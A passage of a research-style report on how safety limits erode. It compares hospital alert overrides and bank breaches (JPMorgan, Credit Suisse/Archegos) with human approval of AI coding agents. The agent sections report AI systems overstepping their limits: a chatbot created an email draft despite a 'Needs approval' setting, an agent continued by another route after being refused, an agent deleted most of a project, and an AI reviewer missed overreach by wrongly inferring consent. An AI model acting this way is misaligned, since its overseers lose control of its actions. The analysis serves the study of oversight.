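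The hospital logged both groups in the same way, so the employees who received no email were under silent logging, and 40% of them repeated the offence. A message showing that someone had noticed changed behaviour. The paper describes the trial as non-randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but those differences would have to be very large to explain a gap between 2% and 40%.

The effect on operators would almost certainly be smaller. Hospital employees know that looking at a neighbour's file is forbidden and could get them fired, so a warning gives them a strong reason to stop. An operator who raises a limit is usually allowed to do so and may believe the raise is justified. A message such as "Why did this agent's limit go from $50 to $200 last night?" carries no comparable threat, and it will soon stop working if nobody reads the answers.

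Still, the trial is a good reason not to count a log as a safeguard against erosion merely because it exists. Someone has to respond to its entries while the operator still remembers the decision. This need not take much time, because a reviewer could follow up every raise above a certain amount and only a random sample of the smaller ones.

The comparison emails in the antibiotic trial were also a response to a log, since they told clinicians how their recorded decisions compared with their colleagues'. A company could send similar emails about raises to agents' limits, but if the emails praised whoever granted the fewest, operators might refuse sensible requests or set very high limits at the start to avoid raising them later. The share of sampled raises that lacked supporting evidence would be a better measure.

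### When a hard limit blocks something needed

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) provides both the clearest experimental evidence for a nearly absolute limit and the best argument against using one carelessly. It reports a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia. Clinicians in the intervention group saw an alert when they ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. The alert left them almost no way to continue with the order on the computer. The control group did not get this alert.

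Clinicians who received the alert gave up the order in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the alert also delayed needed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The researchers judged these delays serious enough to stop the trial early.

The alert fired 194 times in the group that received it. If those clinicians had behaved like the control group, they would have abandoned about 85 fewer orders. That is roughly 21 additional abandoned orders for every delayed treatment. Whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused depends on how harmful the average abandoned order would have been. Most patients who take both drugs do not have a serious bleed, especially if doctors monitor their blood, while a patient with a severe infection may deteriorate within hours without the right antibiotic. The trial was too small to compare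 these harms directly.

An operator deciding whether to make an agent's limit hard faces a similar calculation, weighing the harm of wrongly blocking a raise against the harm of wrongly granting one. Either can be much larger. A needless delay until morning does little harm if the agent is drafting marketing copy, but if it is restoring a failed payment system, each hour of delay may do more harm than the limit could ever prevent. An agent that is about to delete customer records should probably wait even if the delay is expensive, because the records may be impossible to restore.

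The delays in Philadelphia show the danger of a hard limit without a quick way to handle exceptions, not that hard limits are a mistake in general. For an agent, a person on duty could check the log and grant a small extension within minutes. This option has to be restricted enough that people don't use it for every raise, which is easier if the extension expires by itself and someone reviews it the next day. It also has to be available at night and at weekends. If the only person who can approve an urgent raise is asleep, a team with a failing payment system will look for a way around the limit, and may leave the workaround in place afterwards.

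## Audit records and inquiries into limits overridden in hospitals and banks

In a bank or a hospital, one group usually sets a limit and another runs into it while trying to keep a client or treat a patient. Most of the evidence about banks comes from inquiries after large losses, which reconstruct who knew what and who approved what. Hospitals routinely record millions of small decisions, nearly all of which ended without harm.

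### JPMorgan changes the measure

In 2012, the American bank JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office and held positions so large that competitors nicknamed one trader the "London Whale". *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces the events through internal emails and risk reports.

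One of JPMorgan's main limits applied to value at risk, the loss that the bank expected to exceed on only one trading day in 20. In mid-January 2012, the London portfolio helped push the whole bank over its $125 million limit for several days in a row. On 23 January, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved raising the limit to $140 million until the end of the month.

The raise was small and temporary, and the most senior person in the bank had approved it, so taken alone it looks careful. But the Chief Investment Office was also about to replace the model that produced the estimate. When the new model came into use at the end of January, the office's value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach even though the traders had not cut their positions.

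The new model was not better than the old one. The subcommittee found that it contained calculation errors and relied on staff entering data by hand, and the bank abandoned it in May. A better model can also give a lower figure, so JPMorgan could have run both models side by side and kept the old one in force until somebody outside the trading office had explained why the results differed by half.

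The office also breached its other limits. Between January and April 2012, the bank recorded more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels. The portfolio exceeded one limit, on how much it would lose if credit markets moved slightly, by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Over the first three months of the year, the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. With nearly three breaches a day, the risk managers can't have learned much from another one.

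An operator could loosen an AI agent's spending cap in the same way, without changing the amount. If a team decides that failed attempts are the provider's fault and stops counting them, recorded spending falls and a faulty agent can run for longer. Someone who checked only whether the amount had changed would miss the loosening.

### Concessions that outlived their reasons

Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, lost about $5.5 billion after Archegos Capital Management defaulted in March 2021. Archegos invested the family money of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm wrote for a committee of the bank's directors, draws on more than 80 interviews and concludes that the bank's risk systems had identified the danger but staff failed to act on it.

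Archegos bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which Credit Suisse paid it any gains on certain shares and collected any losses from it. Archegos deposited collateral, known as margin. If share prices fell and Archegos could not pay, Credit Suisse would keep the margin and bear the rest of the loss.

Credit Suisse had loosened its margin rules for Archegos years earlier, for reasons that made some sense. In 2017, changes in a portfolio of ordinary shares triggered an automatic demand for more margin, because nearly all the bets were on rising prices. Archegos pointed out that its swaps were mostly bets on falling prices, so the two portfolios balanced each other. The bank removed the automatic demand on condition that no more than 75% of the combined portfolio was bet in one direction. When Archegos exceeded that limit, the bank gave it time to get back under it, in some cases as long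 as five months.

In 2019, Archegos asked Credit Suisse for lower margin on its swaps, saying that a competitor charged less. Credit Suisse checked the portfolio as it stood that May and found that the total margin was almost three times what the bank would lose under severe stress. It then cut the standard rate to 7.5%, from an average of about 20%.

Archegos then used the cheaper terms to build a different portfolio. By the end of February 2020, its swaps no longer offset its shares, so the reason for the 2017 concession was gone, but the bank never restored the old rule. The margin on each swap was also a fixed sum. A $7.50 deposit on a $100 share covers 7.5% of the position, but only 5% if the share rises to $150. By September 2020, the average margin on the swaps had fallen to 5.9%, partly because Archegos's bets had done well.

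Both concessions probably began as adjustments, meaning raises that follow new evidence. They became erosion when the facts changed and nobody reviewed them. An expiry date would have forced a review. Tying each concession to the fact that justified it would have been better, because the margin demand would then have returned once the two portfolios stopped balancing. Similarly, an operator might let an agent delete records without asking because it is working on a test copy of a database. That permission should end when someone connects the agent to the live database.

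### A year of recorded breaches

Credit Suisse had set two limits on what it could lose if Archegos defaulted. The "potential exposure" limit was $20 million, excluding the most extreme 5% of outcomes. The "scenario" limit was $250 million in an imagined market crash. Archegos exceeded both limits for most of the year before it defaulted.

| When | What the bank's measures showed | What the bank did |
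|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure more than ten times the limit | The risk department asked the trading business whether it was comfortable with the margin, and it said it was |
| July 2020 | Scenario loss of $828 million, over three times the limit | Staff discussed a new margin system but never introduced it |
| September 2020 | Scenario loss nearly twice the limit, even under a milder scenario | A senior committee asked for updates and set no deadline |
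| December 2020 | Scenario loss above the $800 million that a whole subsidiary was meant to bear | Staff left the margin on existing swaps unchanged |
| Early 2021 | Both limits still breached | The bank raised them to $50 million and $500 million |

The trading business proposed the milder scenario, arguing that a "Bad Week" was a fairer test than the usual "Severe Equity Crash" because Archegos held easily sold shares in large companies and the bank could end the swaps on any day. The risk department agreed. Staff had also come to distrust the potential exposure figures after the calculation method changed in January 2020, which made those breaches easier to dismiss. The figures may have been unreliable, but in that case staff needed another measure of exposure, and the scenario figures were alarming as well.

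The increase in early 2021 is the hardest to defend. In its annual review, the risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating because its portfolio was concentrated, volatile and increasingly funded by borrowing. Under the bank's guidance, a client with the new rating should have had a potential exposure limit of at most $10 million. The department recommended $50 million in the same review, and the investment bank's chief risk officer signed the exception. All the review's findings supported a lower limit, and the only reason for a higher one seems to have been that Archegos was already far over its limit.

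### Approvers who did not refuse

Several groups were involved in these decisions. The trading business had its own risk unit, a separate risk department set the limits, and from September 2020 a committee of senior executives reviewed the riskiest clients. Credit Suisse had created the committee after another fund's default cost the bank $214 million earlier that year. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting and then not again for almost six months.

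In February 2021, the risk unit and the risk department went further and told the bank's payments staff to send Archegos no money unless both of them had approved it. Between 11 and 19 March, Archegos asked for surplus margin back, and the bank paid out $2.4 billion, all of which both groups had approved. Archegos defaulted a week later.

This is among the most direct evidence in the inquiry of how second approval works under pressure, but it may make the approvers look more careless than they were. The money exceeded what the contracts required, so they may have had little legal ground for keeping it. Keeping it would have meant using the bank's right to demand higher margin, which the business had avoided for years for fear of losing the client. When the risk department suggested asking for another $1 billion, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".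 A second approver for an agent's limit has the same problem if the only way to refuse is to cancel a project that a colleague's department has promised to a customer.

The approvers also had incomplete information. In February, the bank's engineers calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if its swaps came under the margin rules that already applied to its ordinary shares. The inquiry found no evidence that the head of the business's risk unit, who had previously covered Archegos in a sales role, passed this figure to the risk department. He proposed gentler rules that would have required about $1.3 billion, but Archegos ignored the proposal. In March, the committee decided that the bank should ask for $250 million if there was no progress within about a week. This was less than a tenth of what the engineers had calculated a few weeks earlier, but a committee member who saw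 only the last figure might have thought it firm. The NASA reviewers Vaughan studied similarly relied on information from the people they were reviewing.

The risk analyst responsible for Archegos warned his supervisor in 2020 that the business's risk unit was short of experienced people and that a salesman still learning the job was running it. The supervisor agreed, and they raised the matter with the unit, which told them it was making progress. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing about Archegos before 24 March, two days before the default.

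A deadline might have helped more than another approver. If every breach had gone automatically to someone outside the client relationship after, say, ten working days, the group's chief risk officer would have heard of Archegos in the spring of 2020. The officer might also have granted an extension, but would at least have had to make a decision.

### What an inquiry into a loss leaves out

An inquiry with access to emails can establish the order of events well, including embarrassing details, but it is much less able to establish what a different procedure would have achieved. If Credit Suisse had demanded the $3 billion in February, Archegos had paid, and nothing else had changed, the bank would have lost roughly $2.5 billion instead of $5.5 billion. But Archegos might have refused and taken its swaps to another bank, which would have saved Credit Suisse even more, or the demand might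 have caused an earlier default. Each of these outcomes seems better for Credit Suisse than what happened, so the case for acting sooner is strong even though nobody can calculate how much the bank would have saved.

Inquiries also start from failures, a weakness they share with the accident reports behind Rasmussen's theory. Suppose 40 of a bank's clients breach a limit in a year, the bank is patient with all of them, and 39 return below the limit without a loss. An inquiry will describe the fortieth case in detail, which will make the bank's patience look reckless. Whether it was depends on how the 39 avoided a loss and how large the one loss was. At Credit Suisse, a single client's default cost $5.5 billion, so a policy that worked 39 times out of 40 could still have been terrible. But a company deciding how strictly to treat its own breaches would want to know what share of clients recover,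 and the inquiry doesn't include that figure.

Who pays for the inquiry also matters. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a commentary on the finance news site Risk.net, criticises the law firm's report for largely validating the bank's own first response. It adds that British and American regulators later criticised the same business just as sharply, so the report's account of the breaches is probably sound. The report also concluded that the bank's risk controls were adequate and that people failed to use them. That judgement deserves more suspicion, because a bank can dismiss a few executives more easily than it can rebuild its controls.

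### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals restrict which patients' records each staff member can open, but a nurse may suddenly need the record of a patient from another ward. Many systems therefore let staff give themselves access by stating a reason, which the computer logs. Security specialists call this "breaking the glass", after the glass cover on a fire alarm.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on letting staff override access limits by giving a reason. They found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was too large for anyone to check for misuse, and many of the reasons were uninformative or came from a ready-made list.

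There were too many of these reasons for anyone to read, whereas a colleague might well have read the written justifications in the antibiotic trial. A drop-down list probably makes this worse, because choosing "patient care" takes no thought and gives a reviewer no information.

Most of these staff were probably doing their jobs. If a hospital's ordinary rules don't cover the way patients move between wards, staff will have to use the emergency route for routine work, and the few improper uses will be hard to find among the rest. Rostad and Edsberg therefore treated the informative reasons as a guide to what ordinary access should include. An operator whose staff request the same exception for an agent every day could likewise either add it to the agent's standing permissions after checking the risk or change the task so the agent no longer needs it.

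Swedish law requires care providers to review their access logs systematically, according to *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from the country's data protection authority, IMY. This need not mean checking every entry. Suppose a hospital logs 10,000 emergency openings of patient records a month and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Checking them all would take 500 hours, while a random sample of 200 would take ten. If 1% of the openings were improper, the sample would include about two of them. It would miss most offenders, but over a year it would be enough to show whether the problem is growing.

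### Dose limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse programs. "Smart" pumps compare that rate with soft and hard limits that the hospital has stored for each drug.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. On average, every 100 infusions that used the dose-checking software produced 33 alerts. A typical institution ran 223 infusions a day, which works out at more than 70 alerts.

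Staff overrode 92.9% of the alerts for soft limits and 97.8% of the alerts for unusually large changes to the infusion rate. Hospitals that used the dose-checking software for at least 95% of infusions had override rates similar to those of other hospitals.

Hard limits accounted for about 290,000 of some 4.1 million alerts, but for 68% of what Souza and colleagues call "good catches", cases in which an alert led staff to reprogram the pump. That share partly follows from the definition, because the study counts every hard-limit alert as a good catch. It therefore doesn't establish that hard limits are far more effective than soft ones, though they may well be. Staff can also respond to a hard limit by leaving the dose-checking software and running the pump in basic mode, where no limits apply. They ran about 542,000 infusions in basic mode, and the data do not show how many followed a hard-limit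 alert.

The same gap could easily appear in records of AI agents. A developer whose agent is barred from running a command may copy the command and run it by hand. The agent's log would then show a successful block, even though the command had done what the limit was meant to prevent.

People sometimes leave the protected mode because it lacks an option they need, not to get around a refusal. In a study of newborn care, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, staff ran between 11% and 16% of infusions in basic mode. When the researchers asked why, they learned that the pump's list omitted many of the fluids the unit used. The hospital began adding them. Stricter enforcement would have made the nurses' work harder without giving them any way to comply.

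Even a limit that everyone respects may miss most errors. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes an earlier study in which Husch and colleagues examined infusions running on ordinary pumps across one hospital. They found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug, and estimated that smart pumps on their own would have prevented only one of these errors, probably because a dose can be wrong for a patient but still well within the drug's normal range. More favourably, the review *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites a two-year study in an adult intensive care unit that credited the pumps with preventing 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most dangerous. The limits therefore probably stop some very large errors but miss ordinary ones.

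### How many overrides were right

Nurses with perfect judgement would override 93% of alerts if 93% were false alarms, so a 93% override rate is not by itself evidence of failure. Suppose nurses see 1,000 soft-limit alerts and change the dose after 70 of them. They caught every error if only those 70 doses were wrong, but missed at least half if 140 were. The override rate is 93% either way, and Souza and colleagues had no patient information that could distinguish the two cases.

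Determining whether overrides were appropriate requires reviewing individual cases. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) studied about 157,000 warnings that appeared while clinicians were prescribing drugs on a computer. Clinicians overrode just over half of them, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate.

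The share of overrides judged appropriate varied widely between types of alert. Clinicians overrode about 77% of drug allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would have treated the two types alike, when it should have removed many of the allergy warnings and found a stronger way to deliver the kidney ones.

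This is a good argument for sampling decisions about agents as well. If an operator approves 95% of an agent's requests to install software and 95% of its requests to send data outside the company, the two rates don't show which approvals were careless. A reviewer who looked at 50 approvals of each kind could probably tell.

### Limits that held

Inquiries usually follow losses, so they rarely describe limits that held. But some of Credit Suisse's limits on Archegos did partly hold. In the autumn of 2020, the bank's swap traders repeatedly refused to trade certain shares with Archegos at the existing margin. In the two weeks before the default, the bank let Archegos add $1.48 billion of bets on rising prices, but at an average margin of 21.2%, almost three times the standard rate. During the same two weeks, it renewed $13 billion of existing positions for two years, most of them at the old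 7.5% margin, apparently by mistake.

The desk may have been firmer on new trades because it could refuse one by simply not making it, which left Archegos to come back with better terms. To tighten the terms on existing swaps, someone had to call an important client and demand hundreds of millions of dollars. The new trades were also much smaller than the existing positions, so the desk had less to lose by being firm.

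On 25 March, Archegos asked its banks to hold off while it sold its shares gradually. They declined, and Credit Suisse declared a default the next morning. By then Archegos had said its cash was gone, so there was no longer a profitable relationship to protect.

Hard limits in infusion pumps share the swap desk's advantage, because the pump will not start at a forbidden dose until somebody takes another step. This suggests placing an agent's limits where it has to stop and ask before continuing, such as at the start of each new task or block of spending. A team will find it easier to withhold the next $50 than to take a permission away from an agent that three departments rely on. The hospitals' experience with basic mode shows why teams should also check what people do after a refusal. Some of those people will have been right to want a way through, as in the hard-stop trial, where patients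 waited for treatment.

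## How people handle permission limits on AI agents

An approval request from an AI agent works much like a soft dose limit on an infusion pump. The agent stops and asks, and a person can let it continue with one keystroke. Most published figures on how people answer come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the agent's original default, which was to ask before changing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

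### How often people refuse

Claude Code's users rarely refuse a permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accept 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published a few months later, reports 97%. The increase could mean that the agent was making safer requests, that its users had changed, or that people were paying less attention. As with the nurses' overrides, the rate alone can't show that users were careless.

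The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language and appears once, while permission requests can appear dozens of times a day. The rejection rate shows that users are willing to refuse when they can judge what they are shown. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rate doesn't measure whether they would notice a dangerous command.

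To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional software testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had answered at least 50 requests.

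This is the best evidence so far of approval fatigue in the use of agents, though the decline is less certain than it looks. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the people who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. It is more striking that about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Fatigue within the session can't explain that, although habits from earlier work might. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

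Anthropic ran the test to support a product change. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions, and that model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. Fatigue does not affect an automated reviewer, but an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

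Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't apply to sessions in general. Users chose their own mode, so people working on riskier systems may have kept manual approval on. The auto mode percentage would also be lower if the safety software flags more harmless sessions in that mode.

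### Turning the requests off

Many users set up the agent so that it no longer asks for permission. They can run it in a sandbox, an isolated space that limits what it can reach. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability and tasks that need network access break the isolation. Users can also skip permission checks, which requires no upkeep but leaves them unprotected. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks off.

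Other users write standing rules that let some shell commands run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Even if they cover only those with rules, almost half of that group has given up most of the protection. Someone who writes such a rule to stop requests about routine tests also lets the agent run a program that deletes files without asking.

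Standing permissions tend to accumulate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products. They argue that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that no product offers a principled way to narrow it again. Auto mode now partly addresses this. While it is on, it ignores the broadest standing rules and sends the commands they would have allowed to the automated reviewer. The rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

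Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed in 2026, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. The five commercial agents they tested did better on this point, but mostly left users to choose between frequent permission requests and an AI reviewer they could barely see or control.

Michael and Roesner also found that one limit was less strict than it appeared. They set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their original request. An email draft does little harm, but an operator relying on the setting would have wrongly believed that a person approved every such action.

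### Auto-approval and interruptions among experienced users

More experienced Claude Code users use auto-approval more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.

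Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default that never suited them.

The figures compare users with different levels of experience, who may also differ in other ways. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, and many cautious users may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

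The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of monitoring than it seems. Auto-approval lets the agent work longer without stopping, so each turn has more time for an interruption. If experienced users' turns were twice as long on average as beginners', interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per hour of work than beginners made by interrupting 5% of theirs.

People also interrupt mostly to get better work out of the agent. In Anthropic's sample, people made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five most common reasons, which cover about two-thirds of interruptions, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

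The software analytics company Jellyfish has studied how its customers supervise Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* classes supervision as low when the person is active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but in only 9% of turns outside the longest 10%. The difference is partly a result of the definitions, because a turn ends when the person types something, so a turn can only be long if nobody types. Jellyfish also can't distinguish an interruption from a helpful comment, or detect someone who is watching without typing.

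### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is slang for running an agent without approvals.) About 70% came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws.

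Poor human review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on auto-approval. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to make a decision, and six reports involved both problems. The AI model's errors contributed to 168 reports, and faults in the software around the model to 218, so poor review was often only one of several causes.

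Even a rested, careful person can't judge a permission request that leaves out what the action will do. For example, when an agent asks to run a setup script, the request may show the script's name but not what the script will do to the user's files. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files they affect. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the file system as without it, and users had to step in less.

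In one of the reports, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its protection against deletions so that it could clear up some duplicate files. This temporary exception stayed in place after the cleanup, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. If the exception had expired once the duplicates were gone, the user would at least have had to approve the later deletions.

None of this shows how often auto-approval leads to damage. Calculating a rate would require counting sessions with and without auto-approval, including those where nothing went wrong, and nobody has done that across these products. People also report only what they notice and choose to publish. Someone who loses a year's work is more likely to post than someone who restores a file in ten seconds. Someone who had turned off every safeguard may prefer to say nothing.

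Comparing the 80 reports, which are 28% of the total, with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with checks off cannot show how much danger auto-approval adds. The reports cover 13 or more products over two years, while the 25% describes one product in mid-2026. The reports also include 83 weaknesses that had caused no known harm and 49 demonstrations of possible attacks, so the 28% is not a share of accidents.

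### What developers report about their own approvals

Two recent studies asked developers how they decide what to let agents do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, online communities and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

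Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people may not notice their own inattention or may not want to admit it.

The interviews suggest several reasons. One developer found that reading every request "really is exhausting". Another worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". A third said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything. A fourth said clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Only the first two reasons are fatigue in the usual sense. Longer breaks or fewer requests would help with those but would do little for somebody with a deadline in three hours.

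Many developers say they adjust their attention to the risk. In the survey, 76.6% say they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. Over 80% say they are more willing to grant permission when the agent works in an isolated environment. If they do what they say, much of their quick approval is a sensible way to save effort. But in Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a planted command that was clearly dangerous. People have to notice that a risky request is different from the others before they can give it more attention.

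Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Some permission systems learn from past answers. If a tired developer approves 30 similar requests, such a system may treat that fatigue as a lasting preference and stop asking. Anthropic found a related weakness in its automated reviewer. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

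Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee described an agent that carried on by another route after several refusals, and could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast and apparently automated ones. They asked about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

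Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring thorough code review could therefore give a team a false sense of security, because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit what their agents do.

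Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they did not ask whether respondents had already exempted the safest actions from approval in their settings. The 64% is therefore not a rate of mistakes. Roughly one in five developers often let agents read secrets without a close look, which is harder to defend.

### Rules that users write in advance

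People could avoid deciding under pressure by writing rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

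People in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred to the person the other ten, which included all seven that overreached. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

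| | Person approves every action | AI model reviews first | User writes rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests seen | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

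The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with an AI reviewer, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. An "ask" rule is a soft limit, so a person still has to decide when the agent is about to act. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

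It is less clear why this group approved so much when asked. Part of the reason may be that people who chose "never" saw no requests in that category, which left a more permissive set of people answering. But this can't explain the lower overall protection, because automatic refusals also count as blocked actions. Perhaps some participants felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so an operator's confidence in a set of rules is poor evidence that they work.

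The groups were small, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after assigning the other groups, but the result was similar among the 94 participants from the original random assignment. A more serious limitation is that participants had nothing real at stake. They may have approved a $12 insurance policy because it seemed useful and cost them nothing. They were also ordinary consumers choosing among four broad categories, and a developer could write narrower rules.

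The experiment is weak evidence against firm rules because hardly anyone wrote one. All the private-information requests in the simulation were overreach, so "never" would have blocked every one without stopping any requested work. People could not have known this beforehand, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". An operator who can review a month of an agent's past requests can better judge which kinds it never needs.

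Cutting the number of requests did not make people stricter either. The group with an AI reviewer saw 10 requests instead of 18 and blocked slightly less overreach. Fatigue probably had little time to build up over so few requests, so cutting the number might still help someone who faces hundreds.

### Erosion or earned trust

People auto-approve more as they gain experience, and there are two plausible explanations. They may be tired of requests and turn them off without learning anything new about the risk, which is erosion. Or they may have watched the agent work well for months, decided that checking every step wastes time, and started monitoring it instead. That would be an adjustment, provided that they do monitor the agent and catch the problems they would have caught by approving each step.

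Growing trust and growing carelessness probably both occur, sometimes in the same person. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they step back as an agent proves reliable, and about as many said they had become less careful with requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

But other results from Wu and colleagues fit poorly with the idea that developers replace one safeguard with another. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely when asked to approve them, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities only 2.1%. If developers based their trust on risk, autonomy should vary a good deal between writing documentation and security work. Seventy percent of developers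 who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier use might explain both the knowledge of problems and the lax review, but the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

These are answers to a single survey, so they can't show how anyone's habits changed. Records that follow the same people over time could separate the two explanations:

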